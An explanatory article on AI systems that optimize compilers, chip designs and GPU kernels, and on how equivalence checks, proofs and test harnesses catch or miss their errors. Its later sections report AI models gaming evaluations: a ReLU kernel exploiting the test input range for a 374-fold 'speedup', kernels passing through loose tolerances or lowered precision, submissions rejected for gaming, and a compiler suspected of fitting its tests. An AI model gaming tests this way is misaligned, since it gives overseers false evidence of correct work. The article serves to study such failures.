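Compilers make many choices that should affect only a program's speed or size. Inlining, for example, replaces a call to a function with a copy of the function's body, which avoids the call but can make the program longer. Compilers usually rely on hand-written rules of thumb to decide when this is worthwhile. MLGO, a framework from 2021, instead uses learned policies in LLVM to decide when to inline and which values to keep in the processor's few fast registers (Singh, Feng and Saha, *Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization*, 2026). Other systems learn the order in which to run a compiler's optimizations.

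This gives a model very little freedom. As long as every available option preserves the program's meaning, a bad choice makes the program slow or large but not wrong, as in Liu's search for Shellsort gaps.

A choice between legal options can still change what a program does if the program contains undefined behaviour. Suppose the kernel driver had read the field in one function and checked the pointer in another. The compiler might then be able to drop the check only after inlining had put both operations in the same function. Whether the check survived would depend on the inlining policy, but both results would be within the standard and a refinement checker would accept either. The programmer's best protection is to remove the undefined behaviour, or to switch off the optimizations that exploit it, as the kernel developers did.

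The options may also contain bugs, and a model searching for speed can choose options that people have rarely tested. Google's autotuner for XLA tries many ways of cutting a calculation into blocks and keeps the fastest. Its unusual settings were so good at triggering faults that Cano and colleagues turned it into a testing tool, which compares the output under each setting with the output under the default. The comparisons flagged one fault a few days before it reached a customer, but nobody fixed it in time, and the customer's evaluation metrics fell by a factor of 100. The method depends on the default being right, and it must allow some tolerance because correct versions can differ slightly in rounding.

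### A model that proposes rewrites for a checker

LLVM's users often report a missed optimization as a single example, and someone then has to find the general rule behind it. One report concerned the test (16 & (2 << x)) ≠ 0, where << shifts bits to the left. Shifting 2 by x places gives 2^(x+1), which shares a bit with 16 only if x is 3, so the compiler could test whether x = 3 instead. Liao and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to generalize such examples. In this case, it replaced 2 and 16 with any powers of two, 2^a and 2^b, and produced the rule that the test is true exactly when x = b − a. Hydra, an earlier tool that searches for rules without a language model, covered only pairs in which 2^b is eight times 2^a, so that x is still 3.

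A rule that is too general would miscompile programs wherever the compiler applied it. For example, with 8-bit numbers, −(x & 127) is negative exactly when x & 127 is not zero. Since x & 127 keeps only the lowest seven bits of x, it lies between 0 and 127. The rule also holds for any other value V in that range, but it can fail outside it. If V is −5, then −V is 5, which is not negative even though V is not zero. The system therefore sends each proposed rule to Alive2, which can return a counterexample if a condition is missing. A second tool estimates whether the new code takes less work.

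Of 102 examples from LLVM's issue tracker, 90 led to a general rule that passed both checks. Of the 81 examples that involved only integers, 74 did, compared with 35 for Hydra. The researchers also tried weaker models on 62 of the newer examples. The smallest produced 28 acceptable rules, and the best of these weaker models produced 53. Because the same checker judged all the rules, using a weaker model mostly meant missing more optimizations rather than accepting more wrong ones.

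The system failed on 4 of the 16 examples that involved floating-point arithmetic, the computer's approximation of real numbers, compared with 7 of the 81 that involved only integers. One floating-point rule replaces the test 2x + C = 0 with x = −C/2. The two are equivalent in school algebra, but if C is the smallest positive number that the format can hold, −C/2 rounds to zero. The new test would then accept x = 0, although 2x + C equals C. The model supplied the conditions that make this rule correct, which are that C is finite and that halving it is exact. In other cases it missed similar conditions, and the checker rejected the rule.

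The check is weaker when Alive2 runs out of time. The system then halves the number of bits and tries again, so a rule for 32-bit numbers may be accepted with a proof only for 16 or 8 bits. Liao and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the study that a proof at one size does not imply correctness at another. For instance, x & 255 equals x for every 8-bit number, but for the 16-bit number 256 it gives 0. In a later stage, the system tries to extend rules to other sizes and checks each size separately, so rules that pass are proved at those sizes too. For the rest, checking at a smaller size is a sensible way to look for mistakes, but it doesn't prove the rule correct at its original size.

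A developer also has to write the rule into the compiler's C++ code, and the proof does not cover that step. LLVM's maintainers had left one report unresolved because nobody knew how to generalize it. Liao and colleagues posted the model's rule, and a maintainer confirmed that it was correct and general.

### A model that writes the optimized code

Compilers miss many optimizations because they lack information about how the program will be used. Suppose a loop doubles each element of a list b and stores the results in a list a. Handling four elements at once would be faster, but a and b might share memory. If a starts one place after b, each write changes the element that the loop reads next. If b starts out as all 1s, the original loop writes 2, 4, 8, 16, but a version that reads four elements before writing any writes 2, 2, 2, 2. The compiler must therefore add a check for overlap or give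 up the faster version. In C, a programmer can use the keyword restrict to promise that the two lists do not overlap.

A language model could check every place that calls the loop and, if none passes overlapping lists, add the promise that the lists don't overlap. If the model is mistaken, or someone later adds a call with overlapping lists, the program has undefined behaviour and may silently give wrong results. A checker that looks only at the loop would reject the new version even if no caller passes overlapping lists, because the promise adds undefined behaviour to cases that used to be fine.

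*Can Large Language Models Recover Semantic Optimization Opportunities That Compilers Miss?* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SeGaBench, a benchmark of 120 such cases, 100 of them invented and 20 taken from six scientific computing projects. Some depend on a fact about memory, and others on a property of the data, such as a list being sorted, or on recognizing that a complicated loop computes something simple. The researchers gave five models the code and its context and collected five answers per case from each model. The models received no feedback and could decline to answer. A correct answer had to identify the hidden fact, cite evidence for it, and change the code in a way that passed the benchmark's tests.

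| Model | Correct answers | Correct and at least 1.05 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.8% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 81.3% | 63.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8% | 41.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0% | 5.8% |
| Ternary Bonsai 27B | 7.7% | 5.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol recognized the fact in 570 of its 600 answers, and only one of the resulting changes failed a test. Llama scored low mostly because it declined to answer 474 times. Among correct answers, the median program ran 2 to 7 times as fast in the invented cases, depending on the model, but only 1.04 to 1.29 times as fast in real projects.

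These results are better evidence of whether models can find true facts than of whether they avoid false ones. The benchmark includes a case only if the researchers already had a correct and faster version, so it has no programs in which a tempting assumption is wrong. Tests also judged the answers, and a test catches a false promise that lists don't overlap only if it passes in lists that do. The benchmark also allows guarded versions, which run the old code if the assumption fails.

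Singh and colleagues let a model rewrite functions to apply an optimization called lazification, and used Alive2 to check the rewrites. C normally computes a function's arguments before calling the function, even if the function doesn't need them. Suppose a program calls log(level, report()), where report takes a second to run and log ignores the result unless level is high. Lazification instead passes log the code for computing the report, which log runs only if it needs the result. This saves a second on most calls. But if report also deletes a temporary file, skipping it changes what the program does.

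Wyvern, a conventional tool, makes such changes using fixed rules. Singh and colleagues trained Code Llama, an older open model, on 2,307 functions from eight C libraries, together with Wyvern's versions of them. Wyvern had changed 615 of these functions. They then ran the model on LLVM's test suite, which has more than 8,000 functions. Whenever Alive2 or the compiler rejected a rewrite, the model received the error message and tried again.

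Nineteen programs failed at first. Seventeen had only syntax errors, and two also changed the program's meaning. All 19 passed the checker after two to nine rounds of correction, and the researchers observed no changes in meaning in the accepted code. However, the model's programs took about twice as long to run as Wyvern's, averaging 0.2178 seconds compared with 0.1104. The model did at least as well as Wyvern on only 9.8 percent of the benchmarks. It never lazified more functions than Wyvern and usually lazified fewer, perhaps because it had learned to lazify conservatively.

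The perfect record on correctness also warrants some caution. The checks took 2.46 milliseconds on average. Singh and colleagues mention no timeouts or unsupported functions, although both were common in the 2021 tests of Alive2, and they do not explain the difference.

### A model that writes the compiler

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) reports that 16 AI agents wrote a C compiler from scratch. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, ran the agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, for two weeks at a cost of just under $20,000. They had no internet access and produced about 100,000 lines of Rust.

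The C standard is a long document in English, so a machine can't test a compiler against it directly. Carlini instead had the agents work through existing compiler test suites and then try to build open-source programs. This stopped working on the Linux kernel, because every agent hit the same bug and they overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini then used GCC as a reference. A script compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with the new compiler and the rest with GCC. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in the selected files. If it failed, the script switched some of those files back to GCC to narrow down the fault. Each agent could then fix a different file. In practice, the compiler's specification was to pass the tests and to work wherever GCC worked.

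The compiler built a version of Linux that starts on three families of processors, as well as the databases SQLite, PostgreSQL and Redis and the game Doom. It passed 99 percent of the tests in most compiler test suites. The programs it compiled ran more slowly than those GCC produces with all optimizations switched off. On ordinary PC processors, Linux needs a small piece of 16-bit code to start. The compiler could produce correct code for this, but the code was unusable because it took up more than 60 kilobytes and Linux allows only 32. The agents therefore had the compiler call GCC for that part.

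In *The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026), Chris Lattner, who started the LLVM project, cites several design choices as signs that the agents optimized for the tests, and predicts that the compiler won't generalize well beyond its test suite. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* goes further and claims that the compiler hard-codes values to satisfy the tests. The project's README, *Claude's C Compiler*, warns people not to use the code because nobody has validated it.

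In an independent trial, Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026), the compiler handled many obscure features of C but accepted many programs that a C compiler must reject, such as ones that do arithmetic on whole data structures or declare the same variable twice. Its explanation is that the model learned from code that compiles, which contains no such errors. A compiler fitted to valid programs can therefore handle them well and still lack the checks the standard requires to catch programmers' mistakes.

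Regehr (2026) tested the charge most directly, using two of the best-known generators of random C programs, both built by his research group. In an early trial by others, the compiler had silently mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from one generator and 5 of 101 from the other. Regehr reduced each failure to a few lines and asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to repair the compiler, with GCC and LLVM available for comparison. After 11 repairs, he found no further mistranslations in about 200,000 new programs from each generator.

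The bugs were elementary. For example, converting −8 to an unsigned 32-bit number in C gives 2^32 − 8, or 4,294,967,288, but the compiler could treat the result as an ordinary −8. Regehr writes that one would not find such bugs in a serious compiler. Lattner was therefore right that passing the tests had hidden basic faults. But 11 small repairs would hardly have been enough if the agents had built the whole compiler around their tests. The result covers only the parts of C that the two generators use, and Regehr did not try to understand the repaired code. The compiler also barely optimizes, and random testing of established compilers finds most of its bugs in the optimizers.

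One of Regehr's failures was a false alarm because the shortened program contained undefined behaviour. Codex tried to repair the compiler anyway and, in Regehr's words, went "badly wrong". Regehr noticed and threw the work away. Somebody has to know whether the language standard defines a test's behaviour before an agent can safely use the test as a specification.

At Google, agents now also write code for XLA, a compiler that people depend on. They read its source, generate programs that might break it and draft repairs, including the one for the overwritten position 261. Each repair must be short and come with a test that fails without it and passes with it. Other agents look for flaws, and a human maintainer has to approve the result. Cano and colleagues found that an expert can confirm such a bug within seconds. Judging whether the repair is safe can take longer, because it may break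 another part of the compiler. With clear specifications and human review, the models rarely got an index or a number size wrong. They failed mainly on assumptions that one part of the compiler makes about another and that only the maintainers knew. Cano and colleagues recommend turning these assumptions into conditions that a machine can check.

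## Do AI chip-design tools leave the circuit's logic alone?

A chip design goes through several forms before manufacture, and AI tools now work on most of them. Some of these tools cannot change what the circuit computes. Others can rewrite anything, so a later check has to catch any change to the logic. A fault found after manufacture can force a company to remake the chip, and Zheng and colleagues put verification at 60 to 70 percent of the cost and schedule of chip development.

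### From code to layout

Engineers usually describe a digital circuit at the register-transfer level (RTL), in code that specifies what each register holds in the next clock cycle. Logic synthesis turns this code into a netlist, a list of gates and the connections between them. Place-and-route then gives every gate a position, distributes the clock signal and runs the wires. The result is a layout, the set of shapes the factory reproduces in silicon and metal.

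| Step | What it settles | Main checks |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the RTL | What the circuit does in each clock cycle | Simulation, and formal proofs of selected properties |
| Logic synthesis | Which gates carry out the RTL | Equivalence checking of the netlist against the RTL |
| Place-and-route | Positions and wires, with changes to some gates | Timing analysis, and equivalence checking against the earlier netlist |
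| Finished layout | The exact shapes | Design-rule check, and comparison of the layout with the netlist |
| Manufacture | The physical chip | Measurements on the chip itself |

Timing analysis adds up the delays along each path and tests whether every signal arrives before the clock triggers the next register to store it. The design-rule check tests whether the factory can make the shapes. The layout comparison works out which circuit the shapes form and compares it with the netlist.

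Each check covers one step, so a layout can match its netlist even when the netlist is wrong. In *CktFormalizer* (Xiong, Han and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent designed circuits for 168 benchmark problems, and 68 of the designs passed simulation as RTL. The layouts of 66 of these matched their netlists, but only 19 of the 68 still gave the right outputs when the researchers simulated the gates after place-and-route. Circuits that the same model wrote directly in SystemVerilog, a standard hardware language, did about as badly, so some of the failures may come from the tests rather than the circuits.

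### A tool that can only choose positions

AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning to lay out chips. Google introduced it in a 2020 preprint and published it in *Nature* in 2021. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* explains that the system starts with a blank grid, places one component at a time, and receives a reward based on the quality of the finished layout. The components are macros, large blocks such as memories. Other software then fits the small gates around them.

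The netlist is a fixed input to this process. Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?*, write it as a pair (V, E), where V lists the components and their sizes, and E lists the groups of components that the wiring must connect. At each step, the placer picks coordinates (x, y) for the next macro. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DiversePlace*, describe a mask that removes every position where the macro would overlap another or extend past the edge of the chip.

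No sequence of these moves can add a gate, delete a wire or swap two connections, so V and E don't change. The logic is safe for the same reason Liu's search for Shellsort gaps could not break the sort. Nobody has to check a placement for logical errors, even if it looks strange.

A placer can still affect speed, power use and whether the wires fit. Measuring these properly takes too long during training, so most learned placers use an estimate of wire length instead. They draw the smallest rectangle around the points that a wire must connect and take half its perimeter. For points at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 4), the rectangle is 3 wide and 4 high, so the estimate is 7. Zhou and colleagues found that wiring congestion in a leading placer's layouts did not fall steadily as this estimate improved. Google DeepMind calls AlphaChip's layouts superhuman and has used them in every generation of Google's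 TPU chips since 2020, but Chen and colleagues say that placers trained mainly on wire length often fall short of human experts.

A bad placement can also make the chip give wrong answers even when the netlist is right. If the clock ticks every 1,000 picoseconds but two macros are so far apart that a signal takes 1,100 picoseconds to travel between them, the receiving register stores the previous bit. Timing analysis is meant to catch this, so a guarantee that the logic is unchanged is only useful with a separate guarantee that signals arrive on time.

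### Later steps can change the netlist

Once the gates have positions, tools start to edit the netlist. If a path is too slow, they may swap a gate for a larger one that computes the same function but supplies more current to the wire. On long wires they insert buffers, gates that repeat their input. These edits preserve the logic if the tool carries them out correctly. But a tool with a bug could insert an inverter instead of a buffer, and an inverter turns every 0 into a 1 and every 1 into a 0.

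This happens even in very small circuits. In *ChipArc*, Wang, Stoffelen and colleagues (2026) took an encryption circuit from RTL to layout. Synthesis produced 1,406 cells (building blocks such as gates and registers), and the finished layout had 1,495. Of the 89 extra cells, 54 only tie the silicon to the power supply, and 18 help distribute the clock. The other 17 were presumably added to fix timing.

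Some tools also move registers, which engineers call retiming. Suppose one register stores a, another stores b, and an AND gate combines the stored values. A tool can instead put the AND gate first and store its result in a single register. Either way, "a and b" comes out one cycle later. The outputs match in every cycle as long as the new register starts with the AND of the old registers' starting values.

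The registers in the two versions no longer match, so engineers need either sequential equivalence checking or a record of the moves that the checker can use. The physical steps are therefore safe in a weaker sense than macro placement, because people have to trust the tool's edits or compare the netlist again afterwards.

### Adders that are correct by construction

Reinforcement learning can redesign a circuit's logic without risking its function if it can only choose among designs that compute the same thing. Adders are a good example because there are many ways to work out the carries.

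Take one position in a binary addition, with bits a and b. The position generates a carry if both bits are 1, so let g = a and b. It passes on a carry from the right if exactly one of them is 1, so let p = a xor b. Two neighbouring blocks, with the pair (g₁, p₁) for the left one and (g₀, p₀) for the right one, combine into a single block with the pair

(g₁ or (p₁ and g₀), p₁ and p₀).

The combined block generates a carry if the left part generates one, or if the right part generates one and the left part passes it on.

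In binary, 7 + 1 is 0111 + 0001. From right to left, the first three positions have the pairs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1). Combining the second and third pairs gives (0, 1), and combining that with the first gives (1, 0). Combining the first and second pairs instead gives (1, 0), and combining the third with that also gives (1, 0). Either way, a carry enters the fourth position, so the sum is 1000, or 8.

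The grouping never matters. For any three blocks, both groupings generate a carry exactly when

g₂ or (p₂ and g₁) or (p₂ and p₁ and g₀)

is true, and both pass one on exactly when p₂, p₁ and p₀ are all 1. A designer may therefore combine the positions in any arrangement that eventually covers all the positions to the right of each bit.

The arrangement greatly affects speed and size. A 64-bit adder that works strictly from right to left needs 63 combinations, one after another. A standard tree-shaped design needs 192 combinations but finishes in six rounds, because many of them happen at once. An enormous number of arrangements fall between these two.

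Nvidia's PrefixRL, a system from 2021, searched this space with a reinforcement-learning agent that added or removed one combination at a time. A fixed rule then restored any combinations the arrangement still needed, so the result was always an adder, and the agent's mistakes could only make it slow or large. However, the agent could not find an adder that works on some other principle.

### AI that rewrites the RTL

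Language models that rewrite RTL have no such restriction. In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for multiplying matrices, which Google's engineers had already optimized heavily. Google built the change into an upcoming TPU.

Google did not say which bits were unnecessary, but a small example shows how a bit can be unnecessary. The product of two 4-bit numbers is at most 15 × 15 = 225, so four products total at most 900, which fits in 10 bits. If an engineer has set aside 12 bits for the total, the top two are always 0, and the circuit can do without them and the gates that compute them. Removing them is correct only if the circuit adds no more than four products. Five can total 1,125, which needs 11 bits, so an engineer who later adds a fifth could get wrong totals.

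The 2025 announcement said such a proposal "must pass robust verification methods" to confirm that the circuit still works correctly. It did not name the methods, which could range from simulation to a complete proof. A proof seems feasible, because a rewrite that removes a few bits leaves most of the internal wires unchanged, which suits SAT sweeping. Google DeepMind's May 2026 announcement of AlphaEvolve's counterintuitive TPU circuit did not mention verification. That circuit may or may not be the one from 2025. Google has good reason to check its chips thoroughly, but outsiders can't tell from these announcements whether anyone has proved the new circuit equivalent to the old one.

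Published experiments give a better idea of how often AI rewrites go wrong. RTL-OPT is a benchmark of 40 expert-written circuits that a model must improve without changing their function. *POET* (Ping, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1, a model from January 2025, introduced errors in over 25 percent of its attempts.

The problem persists with newer models, at least on larger circuits. *AIChipBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave four AI agents correct RTL for circuits that run small language models. The circuits were designed for an FPGA, a chip whose logic engineers configure after manufacture. The agents had to make each circuit at least 5 percent faster while using at most 2 percent more of the FPGA's basic logic units. Each agent made 384 attempts.

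| Agent | Circuit still correct | Correct and improved enough |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 294 (77%) | 184 (48%) |
| Sol 5.6 | 260 (68%) | 151 (39%) |
| Opus 5.5 | 212 (55%) | 111 (29%) |
| Astra 6 | 199 (52%) | 123 (32%) |

Overall, 965 of the 1,536 attempts ended with a correct circuit. The other 37 percent may include attempts that ran out of time or budget, so they weren't necessarily all faulty rewrites. These circuits have thousands of lines of RTL, so the result is hard to compare with RTL-OPT's.

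"Correct" here means only that a circuit passed a large set of tests the agent had not seen. Wang and colleagues used new inputs and conditions to retest 69 designs that had passed in another part of the benchmark, where agents built circuits or adapted them to a new model. Forty-five of the designs failed at least once within the run length the original tests required. Only 9 of the 85 failing runs involved new inputs alone. In the rest, the memory was slow to respond, the circuit had been reset in the middle of its work, or it started from a later position.

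Errors in what a circuit stores are especially easy to miss. In one example that the researchers constructed, a circuit saves a result before the next part of the chip has accepted it. If that part is busy for a few cycles, the circuit saves the same result again. The current answer is still right, but the memory now holds a duplicate entry. The stored data is first wrong at step 2, and the language model's internal scores are first wrong at step 5. The model doesn't pick a wrong word until step 6, so someone who checks only the first five words will approve the circuit.

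### Accepting a rewrite only after a formal check

One response is to make every rewrite pass an equivalence check. In *LLM-Assisted Verilog Code Refinement for Efficient RTL Clock Gating*, released in November 2026 ahead of a January conference, Chang, Kim and Shin (2027) applied this rule to rewrites meant to save power. A register normally receives the clock signal in every cycle and uses energy each time, even if its value stays the same. Clock gating cuts off the signal when the register has nothing new to store.

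In an 8-bit counter, for example, the upper four bits change only when the lower four are 1111, which happens once in 16 cycles. If the designer splits the counter into two registers, the upper one can go without a clock signal in the other 15. A single AI agent without detailed guidance missed this on a processor's cycle counter, concluding that because the counter changes in every cycle, no part of it could go without a clock signal.

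Chang and colleagues instead used four agents, all running Claude Sonnet 5.5, and gave each one a guideline for a single technique. When an agent submitted new RTL, a commercial tool first checked that it was sequentially equivalent to the original. The system then synthesized the circuit and simulated it under a chosen workload. It accepted the change only if power use fell and the circuit met its timing target and was at most 10 percent larger than the original. After ten failed submissions, the system discarded the agent's changes.

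On five circuits, including two for encryption and a small processor, power use fell by 23.6 percent on average and by 59 percent in the best case. An established commercial tool for clock gating reduced it by 4.1 percent. All of the agents' accepted designs were equivalent to the originals. The checker could not verify some of the commercial tool's changes, and the system rejected those too. A run took up to 84 minutes, mostly because of equivalence checking and synthesis.

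This is close to the division of labour in the argument for oversight, with the original RTL as the specification. Any fault in the original RTL therefore remains after the rewrite.

In the *ChipArc* project, Wang and colleagues had an AI agent write an encryption circuit and then optimize it step by step. The final layout was 66 percent smaller than that of the agent's first version, but the researchers call that version naive, and an expert's would have left less room for improvement. A formal check required each new version to give the same results as the first and to obey rules about its start and finish signals. The check covered every legal sequence of inputs, but only up to a fixed length of twice the longest computation the researchers had measured, plus eight cycles.

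The check found a fault that all the simulations had missed. After finishing a computation, the circuit waited for its start signal to drop before it was ready again, and it ignored a new start signal that arrived during this wait. The tests always left several idle cycles between computations, so they never produced this case. The checker found the fault with a 12-step sequence, and an eight-line change fixed it. As with Alive2's treatment of loops, the checker would miss any fault that needs a sequence longer than its limit.

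A proof assistant such as Lean can remove that limit. Xiong and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to write circuits in a hardware language inside Lean, along with proofs that the circuits meet their specifications for every input stream and every clock cycle. One of the circuits detects a rising edge, which is a change in its input from 0 to 1. On 30 benchmark problems, the model completed 16 proofs when it had to write everything in one attempt, and 19 when it could see after each step what remained to be proved.

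These proofs are weaker evidence about the finished circuits than the clock-gating results are. The model wrote the specifications as well as the circuits and the proofs, so the premise that the AI cannot change what it has to satisfy does not hold. In the one-attempt experiment, 16 circuits had accepted proofs but only 15 passed simulation, so at least one circuit that provably met its specification failed the benchmark's tests. Either the model specified the wrong thing, or the translation from Lean to SystemVerilog, which the proofs do not cover, introduced an error.

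### What an equivalence check leaves out

Hardware has a counterpart to undefined behaviour. Engineers can declare that they don't care what a circuit does in certain cases, and a synthesis tool may then choose whatever makes the circuit smallest. Suppose a circuit receives a decimal digit as four bits, d₃d₂d₁d₀, and must report whether the digit is 9, which is 1001 in binary. The full condition is

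d₃ and (not d₂) and (not d₁) and d₀.

If the input is always between 0 and 9, "d₃ and d₀" is enough to detect a 9, because 9 is the only digit with both of those bits set. The smaller circuit also reports a 9 when the input is 11, 13 or 15. An equivalence checker that is given these inputs as "don't care" cases ignores them and accepts the change as a refinement of the original. But the check does not establish that the rest of the chip never sends an 11. If another block does send one, because of a bug or a later redesign, the new circuit will wrongly report a 9, which the original would not have done.

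Other "don't care" values follow from the circuit itself. As Chang and colleagues explain, a register's contents do not matter while no later logic uses them, and clock-gating tools exploit this. Suppose a register stores a product that the circuit can use only in the next cycle, and a control signal already shows that it won't. The tool can stop the register's clock and leave the old value in place. The outputs stay the same in every cycle, but an engineer who reads the register while debugging will see a different value. That counts as a change of function only if the specification covers more than the outputs.

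Equivalence checking also doesn't measure delays within a clock cycle, because it treats gates as instantaneous. In the *ChipArc* project, the AI's first version of the encryption circuit passed all the functional tests, but its slowest path was 13.69 nanoseconds too slow for the 2-nanosecond clock period. A physical chip running at that clock speed would have stored wrong values.

Digital circuits represent 0 and 1 as ranges of voltage, and neighbouring wires can disturb each other's voltages. When many gates switch at once, the supply voltage can dip and slow them down. Two netlists with identical logic can differ in how much these effects disrupt them, so engineers analyze power and signal integrity separately from the logic.

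An exact comparison hardly makes sense for analog circuits, such as amplifiers, because their outputs vary continuously and their specifications set limits, such as a minimum gain or a maximum noise level. *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, therefore grades circuits by simulating them against electrical specifications. It sends only the finished circuit to a separate environment, so the agent cannot interfere with the tests or the manufacturing-process data. The benchmark stops before layout. During layout, the resistance and capacitance of the wires can move a circuit outside its limits, even though every component is still connected as the designer intended.

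The last gap is that a check covers only the version of the design that existed when it ran. Chang and colleagues tested timing after synthesis but before the tools distributed the clock signal. After that step, one accepted design, an SD card controller, missed its timing target by 4 picoseconds, while the original had 140 picoseconds to spare. Such a small shortfall is probably easy to fix, but the fix would be another edit to the netlist after the equivalence check.

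Speed gains can be lost in the same way. When Wang and colleagues put the agents' circuits from *AIChipBench* through place-and-route, 74 of the 569 successful improvements no longer met the target.

Research systems often prove equivalence early and rely on weaker checks afterwards. *ARES* (2026), a system in which AI agents optimize RTL, uses a formal tool to prove each new version equivalent to the original, because random tests cannot exercise every part of a circuit. It then checks the synthesized netlist only with tests. The *ChipArc* flow runs its formal check before place-and-route and lists no later proof, although the tools then added dozens of cells. Even if the final netlist matches the RTL, it may contain added circuitry that leaves the compared logic unchanged. A company that wants the guarantee to hold for the manufactured chip has to repeat the equivalence check on the last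 netlist, compare the layout with that netlist, and repeat both checks if anyone edits either one.

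## Can tests replace a proof of equivalence?

Proving equivalence takes more effort than many projects can spare, so most systems that let an AI optimize code only test the result. Developers use this approach for GPU kernels, small programs that run on a graphics chip and each do one part of a neural network's arithmetic, such as multiplying two matrices. Faster kernels make AI models cheaper to train and run, so developers have AI systems search hard for speed, and a hard search tends to find gaps in the tests.

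### The usual set-up

In KernelBench, a widely used set of 250 problems from 2025, a model receives a reference program written in PyTorch and must write a faster kernel that computes the same thing. A test program, or harness, runs both on a few random inputs, compares the outputs and times the runs. The reference program is the specification, but the harness checks the kernel against it only on those few inputs.

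Developers also train models against such harnesses. Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, gave GPT-5 a reward of 0 for a kernel with wrong outputs. A kernel that passed, and ran s times as fast as the code from PyTorch's own compiler, earned

1 / (1 + e^(0.8 − s)).

Matching the compiler's speed therefore earned a reward of 0.55, and doubling it earned 0.77. The formula does not depend on how the code became faster, so any trick that passes the comparison and shortens the measured time earns the same reward as a real improvement.

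### Why the outputs need not match exactly

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. Adding 1 twice therefore leaves the number unchanged, but adding the two 1s together first gives 16,777,218. So the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions. GPUs are fast because thousands of threads each add up part of a sum at the same time, so a faster kernel will often use a different order from the reference. A test that required identical outputs would reject that kernel, even if its answer were more accurate.

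The harness therefore allows a tolerance τ. If the reference gives r, it accepts an output k as long as

|k − r| ≤ τ + τ|r|.

The tolerance τ is hard to choose. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, estimate that rounding in a sum of a million 32-bit numbers produces an error of about 0.00012, and that several such steps in a row can raise it to 0.0006. They set τ to 0.001. With a τ of 0.0001, the share of single-operation problems that GPT-5.5 solved fell from 99 to 83 percent, mainly because long sums no longer passed.

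A tolerance wide enough to allow for rounding errors can also let a different function pass. Suppose the task is to average a million random numbers between 0 and 1. The answer is nearly always very close to 0.5, so with a τ of 0.001, a kernel that ignored its input and returned 0.5 would fail only about once in five million tests.

Something similar happened in KernelBench. One problem supplies a 32,768 × 32,768 table of predictions between 0 and 1 and a list of 32,768 targets, each +1 or −1. For these inputs, the reference multiplies each prediction by the target for its column, subtracts the product from 1 and averages the results. A kernel written by the model Kimi K2.6 used the target for the row instead. In a table with two rows that are both 0.9, 0.1 and targets of +1, −1, the correct average is 0.6, but the kernel's is 1.0. On the large random table, every row and every column averages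 about 0.5, so both calculations give roughly 1 − m/2, where m is the average target. The two results typically differ by about 0.00001, and the faulty kernel passed with a speedup of 8.3.

### Right on every test and wrong elsewhere

Another KernelBench problem asks for a faster ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the others alone:

ReLU(x) = max(0, x).

The test harness draws inputs from between 0 and 1, where ReLU, max(0, x), equals x. A program that returns its input unchanged is therefore correct on every test input, but for x = −0.7 it returns −0.7, while ReLU returns 0. GPT-5.5 used this shortcut, and Zhang and colleagues report that it scored a 374-fold speedup on the standard test, the largest in the benchmark.

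A bigger test of the same kind would not have exposed the problem. The input was a table of 4,096 by 393,216 numbers, so each run already compared about 1.6 billion outputs, and none of the inputs was negative. The kernel ran a real ReLU on tables of any other size, so a person who tried it on a few small examples would have seen correct results even for negative numbers. The prompt included the code that generates the test inputs, so the model had access to both their size and their range.

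Zhang and colleagues kept the sizes fixed and varied the values, because tuning a kernel to one size is legitimate. Besides the standard test, each kernel had to pass with its inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. On 35 of the 250 problems, at least one of seven models produced a kernel that passed the standard test but failed an added one. Multiplying by −1 exposed the most failures.

Some of these failures were ordinary mistakes. A quick way to compute a variance is to take the mean of the squares and subtract the square of the mean. For 10,000 and 10,001, this gives 100,010,000.5 − 100,010,000.25 = 0.25, which is correct. But 32-bit floating-point numbers of that size are 8 apart, so both terms round to 100,010,000 and the computed variance is 0. A GPT-5.5 kernel that used this formula was off by less than 0.0001 on the standard inputs and by 0.236 when the inputs were three times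 as large.

A wider set of tests finds far more faults. In *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Shah and Shrestha (2026) retested 2,638 kernels that another project's harness had accepted. They tried new sizes, number formats and extreme values, and ran each kernel several times to see whether the output changed. About 62 percent of the kernels failed at least one test, and 39.5 percent failed in ways that would count as failures at any tolerance.

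Of the 1,043 kernels that make up the 39.5 percent, 868 mishandled infinity or NaN ("not a number"), the value a processor produces for operations such as 0/0. A ReLU kernel may turn NaN into 0, for example, where PyTorch passes the NaN on. Without that test, the share falls to 8.7 percent. The kernels may never have been meant to support such inputs. Shah and Shrestha count them as failures because each kernel was supposed to replace a particular PyTorch program, and that program passes NaN on. This is useful because engineers can see from a NaN in the output that a training run has gone wrong. As with the order of ties in a sort, people have to decide how much of the existing program's behaviour they want to keep.

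### Lower precision and false timings

*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), which describes an NVIDIA benchmark, shows how common such problems are when agents optimize freely. In March 2026, the researchers reported rejecting 589 submissions, or 14.5 percent, for gaming the evaluation. That is a minimum, since it includes only what their checks caught.

The most common fault was lowered precision, found in 259 submissions (6.4 percent). These kernels did 32-bit work in a smaller format, such as 16-bit, and converted the result back. This saves time but can make a long sum badly wrong. The usual 16-bit format keeps 11 significant binary digits, so a running total that grows by 1 at each step stops at 2,048, because 2,049 needs 12 digits. On shorter sums of small numbers, the same kernel may stay within the tolerance.

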